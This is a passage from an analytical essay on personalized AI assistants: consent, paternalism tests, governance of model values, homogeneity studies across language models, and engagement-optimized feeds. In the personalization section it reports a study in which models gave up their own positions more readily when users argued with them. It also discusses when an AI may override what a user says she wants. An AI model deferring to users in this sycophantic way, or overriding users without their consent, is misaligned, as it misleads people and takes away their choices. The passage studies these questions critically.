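If the smoker tells her assistant that she wants to quit and asks it to argue with her whenever she wavers, its arguments are consented guidance. The same arguments are an imposition if the developer trained the assistant to discourage smoking without asking her. Russell and Sunstein both face the problem of whether an AI should go by her words or her purchases. Asking for her consent gives an answer, because she can choose the rule herself, although many users will never say which one they want.

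Laukkonen and colleagues think a central authority might prevent harm but could not define flourishing for everyone, because knowledge of what makes a life good is local and dispersed. Scott said much the same about farming. Laukkonen and colleagues propose polycentric governance, with many legitimate centers of oversight instead of one, an idea they draw from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. They contrast it with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values set by the Communist Party.

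In one version, developers would supply a capable model and other organizations would compete to supply its values. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. An online community could set up a council to decide how strict its AI agents should be, much as volunteer moderators set rules on Reddit. Members who disliked a group's rules could "fork and exit", which means copying the rules, changing them and leaving. Governments could license private auditors to check whether a system upheld its advertised values.

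The homeschooling package is a difficult case because the parent chooses the values, but the child who uses the system cannot fork or exit it. More generally, a community that writes its own rules can still impose them on its weaker members. In Tanzania, moving decisions to the village did not always help poorer people, because old elites took over many village administrations.

### When an AI may override someone

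Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may, for the sake of a user's long-term good, resist what she says she wants. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) offer a test based on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situation by what they are actually able to do and be. An older woman can read library books, for example, only if she can see, knows the language, can get to a library and lives where nobody would turn her away.

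London and Heidari write this as *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Here *b* is what she manages to do and be, *x* is her resources, *s* is the society around her, *c* is her own characteristics, and *f* is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of every *b* that she could choose. An AI system can enlarge or shrink that set, and they set two minimum conditions for it:

1. It must leave her able to live above a basic threshold in areas such as health, bodily integrity and practical reason.
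2. For each of the best lives open to her, it must leave her one that is at least as good by her own values.

A life counts among the best if no other available life is better on one of her values and at least as good on all the rest. Suppose an older man cares about privacy and safety and rates his options like this:

| Option | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone without monitoring | 8 | 5 |
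| Living alone with cameras that report to his daughter | 4 | 10 |
| Moving to a shared ward | 3 | 6 |

The ward is worse than the cameras on both counts, so he loses nothing important if it closes. But if his daughter installs the cameras without his agreement, she takes away one of his best options. The cameras have the higher total, 14 against 13, but London and Heidari do not add the scores. He may not be willing to give up his privacy for any amount of safety. A device that only called for help when he fell might score 8 and 7, which would pass.

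Read strictly, the second condition would also block a reservoir that displaced ten families to benefit ninety, unless the ten got something at least as good by their own values. This requirement protects people much better than adding up everyone's gains and losses, but it might stop many useful public works.

London and Heidari accept that paternalism is sometimes justified. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a woman who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that she boards a downtown train, and her friend drags her off it. He is justified only if four things are true:

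1. He knows what she would choose if she were well informed, given her own goals and values.
2. She is unaware of a fact that would change her choice.
3. He has no way to tell her in time.
4. What he does burdens her no more than the mistake would. He may pull her off the train but not injure her.

If any of these requirements is not met, the paternalism is unjustified. Personalization helps with the first, since a system with detailed information about a person can better predict what she would choose. But an assistant that can talk to its user will rarely meet the third, because it can almost always simply tell her. The exceptions are mainly emergencies, such as a car that brakes when its driver is distracted. Tanzania's officials faced no such emergency, since they had years to explain their plans to farmers.

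The smoker usually knows the risks, so an AI could not justify overriding her on these grounds. But she could ask it to restrict her. London and Heidari mention software that stops people from sending drunken messages by making them solve a math problem first. They also imagine a system that an older person could set up to cut off scam calls. They approve of such tools because the user starts them herself to prevent something she can foresee, and because the restrictions are narrow and temporary. They still want as little paternalism as possible, since outsiders will often be wrong about what someone values.

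### Limits on personalization

Some people would use a personal AI to harass others or plan violence, so users cannot author everything. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three layers of control:

1. Laws forbid some outputs, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants.
2. Companies add limits of their own. One might let users create a model that tells "anti-woke" jokes, while another might permit only centrist political positions.
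3. Users adjust whatever remains, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers.

Users cannot override a company's limits, and companies cannot override the law. The refusal that Zuckerberg complained about came from the company's layer.

An earlier version of the proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), distinguishes companies that supply a model from companies that build applications on it. If the supplier of a popular model restricts how far people can personalize it, the restriction applies to every application built on that model. Ten assistants from ten companies that use the same model may therefore offer less choice than they appear to.

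Kirk and colleagues also distinguish tailoring one model to a person, which they compare to a bespoke suit, from letting her choose among several, which they compare to buying one off the rack. A tailored model fits her better, but she still depends on whoever tailors it. They do not claim that she would endorse its results on reflection, especially if it infers her preferences from her behavior instead of asking her.

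### Ways to control a system or leave it

On most social networks, one company both runs the network and decides what users see. On Bluesky, users can choose an independent service to select and order the posts that the app displays. A user can switch to another service without losing her account or contacts, which removes much of what Törnberg says keeps people on large platforms. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which recommends posts about academic papers. The feed's developers shared their code so that others could build similar feeds. An AI assistant could work the same way if one company supplied the conversation and another, chosen by the user, decided which cars or restaurants to recommend.

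Portable memory would let a user move what one assistant has learned about her to another, as a file of her preferences, past decisions and standing instructions. This is fairly easy if the memory consists of written notes, but much harder if the company has adjusted the model's internal numbers to suit her, because a rival's model could not use those adjustments. The file might also include what she told the assistant but leave out what it had concluded about her.

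A duty of loyalty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a lawyer must do for a client. A trustee who secretly profits from the role can be liable even if the beneficiary loses nothing. If choice engines owed buyers a similar duty, a regulator could act, without proving that another car was better, against one that secretly ranked cars by commission. But an honest company with a mistaken idea of what is good for people would not breach the duty.

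Developers can also publish their systems' aims. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic issued a constitution of about eighty pages for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, these documents set out how a model should settle conflicts between instructions and what character it should have. A December 2025 update to the Model Spec included the instruction to "love humanity". Few users will read eighty pages, but journalists and researchers can compare the text with the model's behavior, and each version with the next.

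When developers publish the aims, users learn who set them but gain no power to change them. Some developers have therefore asked the public to help set them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic to recruit a representative group of about a thousand people, who drafted principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased on several measures and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec in response, but it rejected proposals on custom political content and erotica because of the risks.

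In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) argues that participation without power is not democratic. He cites a review of 80 projects that invited people to take part in designing AI. Only three involved them throughout, and only ten let them help set the system's scope and purpose. By his standard, OpenAI's survey was a consultation, because the people surveyed could not overrule the company, though it may have been right to reject those proposals.

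### How many people use these controls

Bluesky offers the most direct evidence on demand for user-chosen ranking. Its *2025 Transparency Report Overview* says the network grew from 25 million to 41 million users during 2025, but BusinessGhana's *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* reports a 40 percent fall in daily active users over the year to October 2025. Both can be true, because the total can keep growing while existing users stop visiting.

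SocialPilot's *Bluesky Statistics*, citing the Pew Research Center, reports that 4 percent of US adults use Bluesky. That is the most who could have gained this control by picking their own feed there, and the true share is probably lower, since the 4 percent includes people who never change the default.

Some people who do choose a feed seem to value it. *Paper Skygest* reports sustained use of a feed for academics, and people who adopted it interacted more with posts about research. But a feed like this attracts people with an unusually clear idea of what they want to read.

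A small competitor can also influence a large one. While Bluesky was growing quickly, Meta gave all users of its Threads network custom feeds, according to EMARKETER's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains*. Users can build feeds from keywords and selected profiles, and pin up to 128 feeds to the home screen. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that competition spread the idea. Meta kept its own algorithmic feed as the default, so users who do nothing still see what Meta selects.

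If few people change the default, most might be content with it, or changing it might take more effort than they can spare. Kirk and colleagues point out that minority groups may have to do the most work, because the defaults suit them least.

### Whether consent and exit hold up

Consent is weak protection if a woman renews her assistant's instructions only because she has come to share the assistant's priorities. London and Heidari can't settle this with their model because it treats a person's values as fixed. But they consider it deception to control what someone knows in order to steer her choice. An assistant that hid its rivals' strengths would therefore fail their test, even if she agreed to keep it.

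The timing of consent also matters, because her first instructions came before the assistant had much influence on her. She could have set them to expire or asked for a yearly reminder of what she originally wanted. She could also have an assistant from another company review them. It would have its own influences, but they would be different ones, provided that the companies' systems really differ.

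Switching assistants also has a cost. Suppose a rival assistant would serve a user better once it knew her, but teaching it about her life would cost her $120 in time and mistakes. If she expects to use it for two years, that is $5 a month. Her current provider can therefore make its service nearly $5 a month worse than the rival's, perhaps by steering her toward advertisers, before she gains anything by leaving. If portable memory saved three quarters of the teaching, that margin would fall to $1.25 a month. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a right to leave is worth more when people can take their history with them.

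London and Heidari warn that a company can also use such dependence to threaten its users. For instance, once people need a service to find work, the company can demand more personal data by threatening to lock them out. Portable memory would weaken the threat, but it would also let a less scrupulous provider learn a new user's weaknesses on her first day.

Many people don't choose the AI systems that affect them. Gautam describes a study of Danish clinicians whose new AI system for health records made them collect data in a way that didn't suit their work. They could not refuse it, so they devised workarounds. A job applicant whose résumé goes through screening software has even less choice and may not know the software exists. A competitive market offers such people little protection because the employer is the customer, so they would need legal rights or a union.

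Finally, competing providers may converge, and switching between them would then change little. *Personalisation within bounds* warns that even users of personalized models may drift toward the technology's defaults. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that communities can adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, without paying to train their own. But an adapted model may keep many of the original's tendencies, so they also want the underlying models to differ, though very few companies can afford to build them.

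## Individual means and uniform ends

AI assistants can give two people very different advice and still push them in the same direction. Russell expects assistants to tailor both their goals and their methods to the person they are helping, while Farrell and Fourcade think they may tailor only the methods.

### What personalization leaves behind

Suppose each person has an ideal amount of daily exercise, given everything else they care about. The ideals average 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. A recommendation's error is the square of the gap between it and the person's ideal, so that large misses count for more.

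1. A ministry recommends 40 minutes to everyone. Each person's miss is their distance from the average, so the mean squared error is 10², or 100.
2. A personalized system estimates each person's ideal. Its estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3, so the mean squared error is 3², or 9.
3. The system makes the same estimates but adds *b* minutes to every recommendation, perhaps because its designers value fitness more than its users do. If *e* is the estimation error, the squared miss is (*e* + *b*)² = *e*² + 2*eb* + *b*². The first term averages 9, the second averages zero because the estimates are right on average, and the third is the same for everyone. The mean squared error is therefore 9 + *b*².

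A ministry could also have a bias, which would raise its error to 100 + *b*².

| Shared bias *b* | One rule for everyone | Personal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 116 | 25 |
| 10 | 200 | 109 |

Personalization reduces the error by 91 in every row, so a personalized system always does better than a ministry with the same bias. But it does worse than an unbiased ministry once *b* is above about 9.5. Learning more about each person wouldn't help much at that point, because even perfect estimates would leave an error of 100 when *b* is 10.

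A bias like this is hard to spot from the recommendations. If a woman's ideal is 30 minutes and her brother's is 50, a system that estimates both ideals perfectly but has a bias of 10 minutes recommends 40 to her and 60 to him. The plans look carefully tailored because they differ by 20 minutes, as the ideals do, but each is 10 minutes too long.

Estimation errors also tend to cancel out across a population, but a shared bias does not. Among a million people, the average estimation error would typically be about 0.003 minutes, while the average bias would still be 10 minutes. A shared bias matters most when small changes add up. If assistants persuaded everyone in a town to spend slightly less time helping neighbors, the town could lose its volunteer fire brigade even though no one had changed much.

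Feedback may not remove the bias, as in the closed loop that Farrell and Fourcade describe. A system that measures success in minutes of exercise will use the woman's complaints to find a better way to get her to 40 minutes, just as a social media feed uses people's reactions to raise engagement.

### Thrive AI Health

In July 2024 the OpenAI Startup Fund and Thrive Global, Arianna Huffington's behavior-change company, announced Thrive AI Health, a joint company that would build an AI health coach. Thrive Global (2024) said the new company's mission was to give more people access to expert-level coaching, and Fortune (2024) reported that Huffington and Sam Altman had in mind the 130 million Americans with at least one chronic condition.

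The founders of Thrive AI Health promised "hyper-personalization." According to The Hill's *Sam Altman, Arianna Huffington to launch personalized AI health coach* (2024), the coach would tailor its advice to a person's biometric data and preferences. But the company had already chosen what to change. Hagen, in *OpenAI Startup Fund, Thrive Global launch new company Thrive AI Health*, lists five areas: connection, sleep, fitness, stress management and food. The list rests on the claim, reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that these five behaviors influence every aspect of health.

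A coach like this might suggest different means to different people, such as blackout curtains to a nurse on night shifts and a walk between fares to a taxi driver. But suppose the driver would rather spend his evenings studying for a better job. Studying is not one of the five areas, so unless he can change the coach's purpose, it may treat his studying only as a reason he sleeps too little.

The product has had less attention since its launch. Later in 2024, TechRadar's *The AI health coach from OpenAI and Arianna Huffington* described a briefly leaked demo as a limited version of ChatGPT that used data from wearable devices to design workouts. It is unclear whether the company has since released the full coach, so Thrive is an example of a design rather than evidence of how such a coach affects people.

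### When a shared end is harmless

A defender of Thrive could say that its list is uniform because people have the same needs. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy, and health is useful for almost anything else they might want, such as raising children, writing novels or winning elections. A system that steers everyone toward health would then have a bias close to zero. London and Heidari rely on a similar idea when they require an AI system to leave people above a basic threshold of health.

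This defense works well for people below the threshold. Suppose people ideally need between six and a half and eight and a half hours of sleep. A coach that helps someone go from five hours to six and a half has helped her, wherever she falls in that range. Beyond that, it needs more information about her. A student finishing a thesis may sensibly accept seven hours when eight would be healthier, and a coach that kept pressing her to sleep more would put her health ahead of what she wanted it for.

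People also agree less as the goal becomes more specific. Almost everyone wants to avoid a heart attack, but people differ greatly in how much company they want. Thrive lists "connection" alongside sleep. A writer who likes to be alone for weeks may not be neglecting her health, or may gladly accept whatever harm the solitude does her.

People can also support a goal while opposing the arrangements that come with it. Tanzania's villagers had little reason to reject schools or clean water, but many objected to where they had to live and what they had to plant to get them.

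### Summit Learning

Summit Learning, an online program for schools, faced that kind of objection. Facebook engineers had supported it, and in 2018 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, was still a long-term engineering partner. Zuckerberg wrote in 2015 that the program would help meet each student's needs and interests and free teachers to act as mentors.

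In November 2018 nearly 100 students walked out of the Secondary School for Journalism in Brooklyn to protest its use of Summit Learning's online platform, as Genota (2018) reports in *Brooklyn Students Protest Use of Online Learning Platform Designed by Summit Learning*. Students said they spent hours a day looking at a screen and had to teach themselves. Some said the material was too easy and that they could easily cheat. According to EdSurge's *‘Dear Mr. Zuckerberg’* (2018), they had already complained repeatedly to the principal, and their parents had called the school, but nothing changed. After the walkout they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg.

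Protests followed in Kansas, where students at a McPherson middle school walked out in January 2019 chanting "No Summit." The education historian Diane Ravitch, a critic of the program, quoted the local paper's account on her blog. Ravitch (2019) called Summit computer-based instruction rather than personalized learning. A New York Times story, reproduced in Ravitch's *Kansas*, quoted a parent who said the children "all looked like zombies." It also reported that high school students in nearby Wellington held a sit-in and that parents organized in living rooms and churches.

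Other people liked the program. In a retrospective that the National Education Policy Center republished, Annie Thomas, a parent in Colorado, said that students who understood something quickly could move on without waiting for the class. The retrospective also mentions parents' fear that Facebook would get their children's data. Summit said Facebook could not get it. After the Kansas protests, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said that it took the concerns seriously, that Summit was working with the schools and parents there, and that many schools loved the program.

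Thomas and the protesters were mostly talking about different things. She praised the individual pace, which Summit had personalized. They objected to the amount of screen time and self-teaching, which came with the program whatever a student's pace. If a student wanted a teacher to explain fractions at the board, the program could only give her easier or harder fractions on the screen. So personalization may leave some of the means uniform too, because the people who design a system decide which differences between users it can respond to.

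Summit's leaders blamed the trouble in Brooklyn on administrators there, who they said had botched the introduction by starting every grade at once and not training all the teachers, according to *Brooklyn Students Are Protesting Silicon Valley’s Favorite Education Program* (2018). That could well explain part of the trouble, but not the Kansas protests unless schools there had made similar mistakes. It also doesn't answer the complaint that students who disliked the program could not opt out. The protests are poor evidence of how most students felt, though, because reporters are more likely to cover walkouts than contented classrooms.

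### Similar answers from different models

Thrive and Summit each had one set of designers. Many companies make the general-purpose language models that people increasingly ask for advice, so one might expect those models to be more varied.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with more than 70 models, and they report 25 in detail. They had each model answer 100 real requests 50 times each. The requests had no single right answer; one, for example, asked for a motto. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the researchers could score how similar any two answers were, with 1 for identical meaning and values near 0 for unrelated texts.

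In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, and models from different companies used the same whole phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

These scores overstate how much the answers converge, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. The answers in the original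 study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

They also point out that Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, though, and nobody knows how many would make it if given the same request.

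*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the content of language models' answers from their style. It compares 18 models on a scale where 1 means answers from different models are as alike as answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than randomly paired answers. Overall meaning scored 0.905, while a measure of shared wording scored 0.341. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from different models became less alike in wording and format but more alike in overall meaning. A user who switches assistants may therefore get much the same advice in a different style.

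### Whether models favor the same values

A shared bias in values would be more serious than an overused metaphor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests that reflected different values. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might appeal to faith and another might say that healing takes time.

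The study compared people's and models' values on two dimensions, one running from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both. But when answering in English, the 21 models the researchers tested fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which matched only 41 percent of people's scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and security-minded answers.

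This bias can survive personalization. Suppose a religious widower's assistant learns his tastes by offering him four answers at a time and recording which he picks. In the study, a set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one 15 percent of the time on average. Most of his choices would be among secular answers, so the assistant could learn which kind of secular comfort he prefers without learning that he would rather have a prayer.

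In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and relationships, and had three models choose between two options for each. All three favored options that the researchers classed as exploration and growth over those classed as benevolence and connection. The models responded to context, giving security more weight on a women's advice forum than on a career forum, but connection still came last overall.

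Chen and colleagues recorded only the models' choices, so it isn't clear that people would have chosen differently, or that the models chose badly. Someone who asks strangers whether to leave a friendship may already have good reasons to leave. They also used an AI model to label each option with a single value, which is a simplification. The result is still a plausible example of a shared bias, because many people who would choose connection may be getting advice from models that tend to choose against it.

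In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether conversation with a model changes people's priorities. They recruited 200 American adults to write advice about other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city the person's partner would not like. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

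After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. Compared with people who read the summary, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), and the shift was similar for all three models. Yet the researchers found no sign that participants came to rank their values more alike. This resembles the arithmetic, where a shared bias moves everyone by a similar amount and leaves the differences between them intact.

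The effect had mostly vanished by the next dilemma, where nobody used AI. Its cause is also uncertain, because participants who talked to a model spent several minutes longer on the task than those who read the summary. No group talked to a person, so discussing a dilemma with anyone might have the same effect.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) finds that models differ in the values their work reflects, even across versions from the same family. So the evidence supports the view that models share some tendencies but not a single set of values, which leaves room for choice between them.

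### How a developer's rules reach every user

Some shared ends come from decisions that developers make deliberately and publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In outline, a rule gets from the document to the user like this:

1. The developer describes how the model should behave. For example, it might write that the model should encourage lonely users to contact friends.
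2. People or other AI systems judge sample answers against that description, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well.
3. Every user gets the resulting model. What it remembers about a person can change how it encourages her, such as which friend it mentions, but by default it still encourages her.

The rule then applies the same end to all the model's users, including the few who want to be left alone. With hundreds of millions of users, a small change to the document could influence more people than most laws do.

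Many rules are not ends in this sense. A ban on helping people make weapons denies users one kind of help and leaves them free to pursue nearly anything else. Honesty is also a shared standard, but it serves most people's plans. Rules that describe a good outcome for the user deserve more scrutiny.

Training in the second step can create shared ends that nobody wrote down. Developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed.

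Disagreement among users is a problem even for an accurate reward model. Suppose 13 of 25 people prefer a blunt answer and 12 prefer a gentle one. A model that always gives the blunt answer pleases 52 percent, while one that alternates pleases 50 percent on average. If the developer trains for the highest average score, everyone gets the blunt answer. A model that learned each person's preference could please all 25, but only if someone had designed it to treat bluntness as the user's choice.

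It seems unlikely that the rules for 21 models all call for secular answers to grief. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similarities between models may come from shared training data, or from training on text that other models wrote, but they tested neither explanation. If they are right, someone who reads a developer's rules will learn only some of the ends its users share.

### Attempts to personalize the ends

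Developers can reduce this uniformity fairly easily. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a security-minded one from 30 to 53 percent. The models could evidently express these values but usually did not by default. Schaeffer and colleagues had more mixed results when they asked for original metaphors. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

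A system that can offer more varied answers must still choose which one to give a particular person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) proposes building a profile of each user's priorities among 19 values that psychologists have tested across cultures. When the user asks for advice, the system identifies the relevant values and writes an answer that reflects her priorities. For the dilemma about the better job, it might emphasize achievement to one person and loyalty to another.

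This goes much further than choosing which friend to mention, because two users can get advice that serves different ends. The list of 19 values is still the same for everyone, but it is broad. Someone who cares about something missing from it is probably better served than someone whose coach recognizes only five areas of health. The larger risk is that the system gets a user's profile wrong, or keeps following it after she changes her mind.

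Ordinary personalization seems to change a model's manner in every setting, but its substance only in some. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine leading models and found that information about the user made all of them more emotionally attuned to her. When she asked for personal advice, they also used what they knew about her to challenge her view of the problem more. But when she argued with them as an equal, they gave up their own positions more readily. A model that gives way in an argument may have learned to agree with the user without learning what she wants from life.

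The most direct way for an assistant to learn what someone wants it to aim for is to ask, and Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of user-authored support requires this. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* recommends that assistants ask more, for instance by learning whether a shopper cares about buying eco-friendly products and remembering the answer. It also notes that current assistants often avoid follow-up questions to spare users the effort. When an assistant doesn't ask, the shopper gets whatever balance of price and environmental harm its training produced, and so does everyone else who didn't state a preference.

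## What engagement-optimized recommender systems show

Social media companies have personalized feeds for billions of people over many years, mostly by watching how they behave, and they ask users even fewer questions than assistants do. These feeds are the longest-running example of machines adapting to individuals on a large scale. The companies have mainly aimed at engagement as a stand-in for what people value, and it turned out to be a poor guide. An AI that aimed at people's good might do better, depending on why engagement failed.

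### How a feed chooses posts

A recommender system is a program that picks items for someone from a collection too large for her to search. On a social network, it works roughly like this:

1. It gathers candidates, narrowing a huge number of recent posts to a manageable set from accounts she follows and others she might like.
2. It predicts how likely she is to react to each candidate in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.
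3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen and adds the results into one score.
4. It ranks the posts by score and shows her the top ones.
5. It records what she does, and the company uses those records to retrain the predictions.

Suppose a taxi driver checks his feed between fares. The company that runs the feed gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10 and lingering on a post a weight of 5. The weights are invented.

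| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance he lingers | Score | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at his political party | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| Friend's wedding photo | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Guide to tax rules for drivers | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The insult comes first because he is fairly likely to reply to it. If the company reduced the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the order would reverse, even though its predictions about him would be the same. A company that uses one set of weights for everyone therefore gives each user a different feed but pursues the same goal with all of them.

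If the driver answers the insult, the system counts that as a success, and after retraining it may show him more insults. He could also press a button to reject the post, but Milli and colleagues note that companies rarely get such signals, so they still rank mainly by engagement.

### When people watch more than they want to

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this idea can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. In the paper's example, a party guest absentmindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it.

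Their model divides a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2." It describes a session on a platform with four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item tempts system 1 straight into the next one, whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

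At first she gains *v* − *W* from each item, for an average of 1/(1−*q*) items. Then she has had enough, but system 1 keeps her there for another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each of those costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

- expected items viewed = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)
- expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If the net value of a visit would be negative, system 2 keeps her away from the platform altogether. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts more moreish, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9:

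| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The company can see how many items a user views but not what they are worth to her. Each change to the feed seems to please her a little more, until she suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when feeds differ only in moreishness, meaning how strongly they tempt the user to keep viewing, the feed that maximizes engagement is worth nothing to her.

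Better posts also lengthen sessions. If the company removed all moreishness and instead raised *q* to about 0.93, she would again view 14 items on average, but they would be worth 7 to her instead of 1. The company could not tell from session length alone which kind of change it had made.

Moreishness can be good for her if tempting content is also more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.4 for each unit of *p*. Then a feed with *p* = 0.5 is worth 6 to her, compared with 5 for a feed with no moreishness. But engagement keeps growing until *p* is about 0.9, when the feed is again worth nothing to her.

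A helper with no financial interest in the outcome would face the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser add-on that reorders a user's feed for her benefit. If it relies only on data about her behavior, it too will end up favoring whatever engages her most. A personal AI that learned mainly from behavior would have a similar problem, however good its designers' intentions.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, so it also assumes an answer to the smoker's case. Törnberg and Uitermark would probably object, because they regard both sides of such a conflict as parts of a person's true self. But if a woman spends an hour on something and wishes she had stopped after ten minutes, a company that counts only the hour misses something she would want it to know, whichever part of her is the real one.

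Engagement can also mislead when a person has no inner conflict. A student might check an app all day because her classmates make their plans there, and still prefer that none of them used it. Her behavior would look the same as that of someone who loved the app.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preference diverge on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order, judging the emotions in each one, describing how it made them feel and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

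The results below compare Twitter's ranking with the chronological list, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
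| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking strengthened every emotion the researchers measured. They had expected it to make readers feel happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds partly on whether people come back.

Engagement does reflect some of what people want. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter chose, and the clear failure was in politics. But a gain of 0.06 standard deviations is small for a system that had so much information about each person. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so the company gained more of their time while giving them, by their own account, only a very modest improvement.

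The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and they made readers happier. But the political improvement came mostly from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

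It may not be enough for an AI to serve people's considered preferences. Many people want a feed that agrees with them, and giving each of them one may be bad for the public as a whole even if every individual is satisfied.

Changing how the researchers broke ties between tweets helped with this. Participants could answer only "yes," "indifferent" or "no" about each tweet, so many tweets had the same rating, and the researchers had originally chosen among them at random. When they favored the less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell greatly and participants' exposure to their own side did not increase. The researchers had added a value of their own, but it affected only the choice between tweets that a participant had rated equally.

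The audit had several limits. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, while ordinary users scroll past many. Twitter's ranking supplied about half the tweets available for the third feed. With a larger pool, people might have chosen respectful posts from the other side. The audit also studied each person at only one moment, so it could not show whether a ranked feed has a lasting effect on anyone's opinions.

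### Experiments that changed people's feeds

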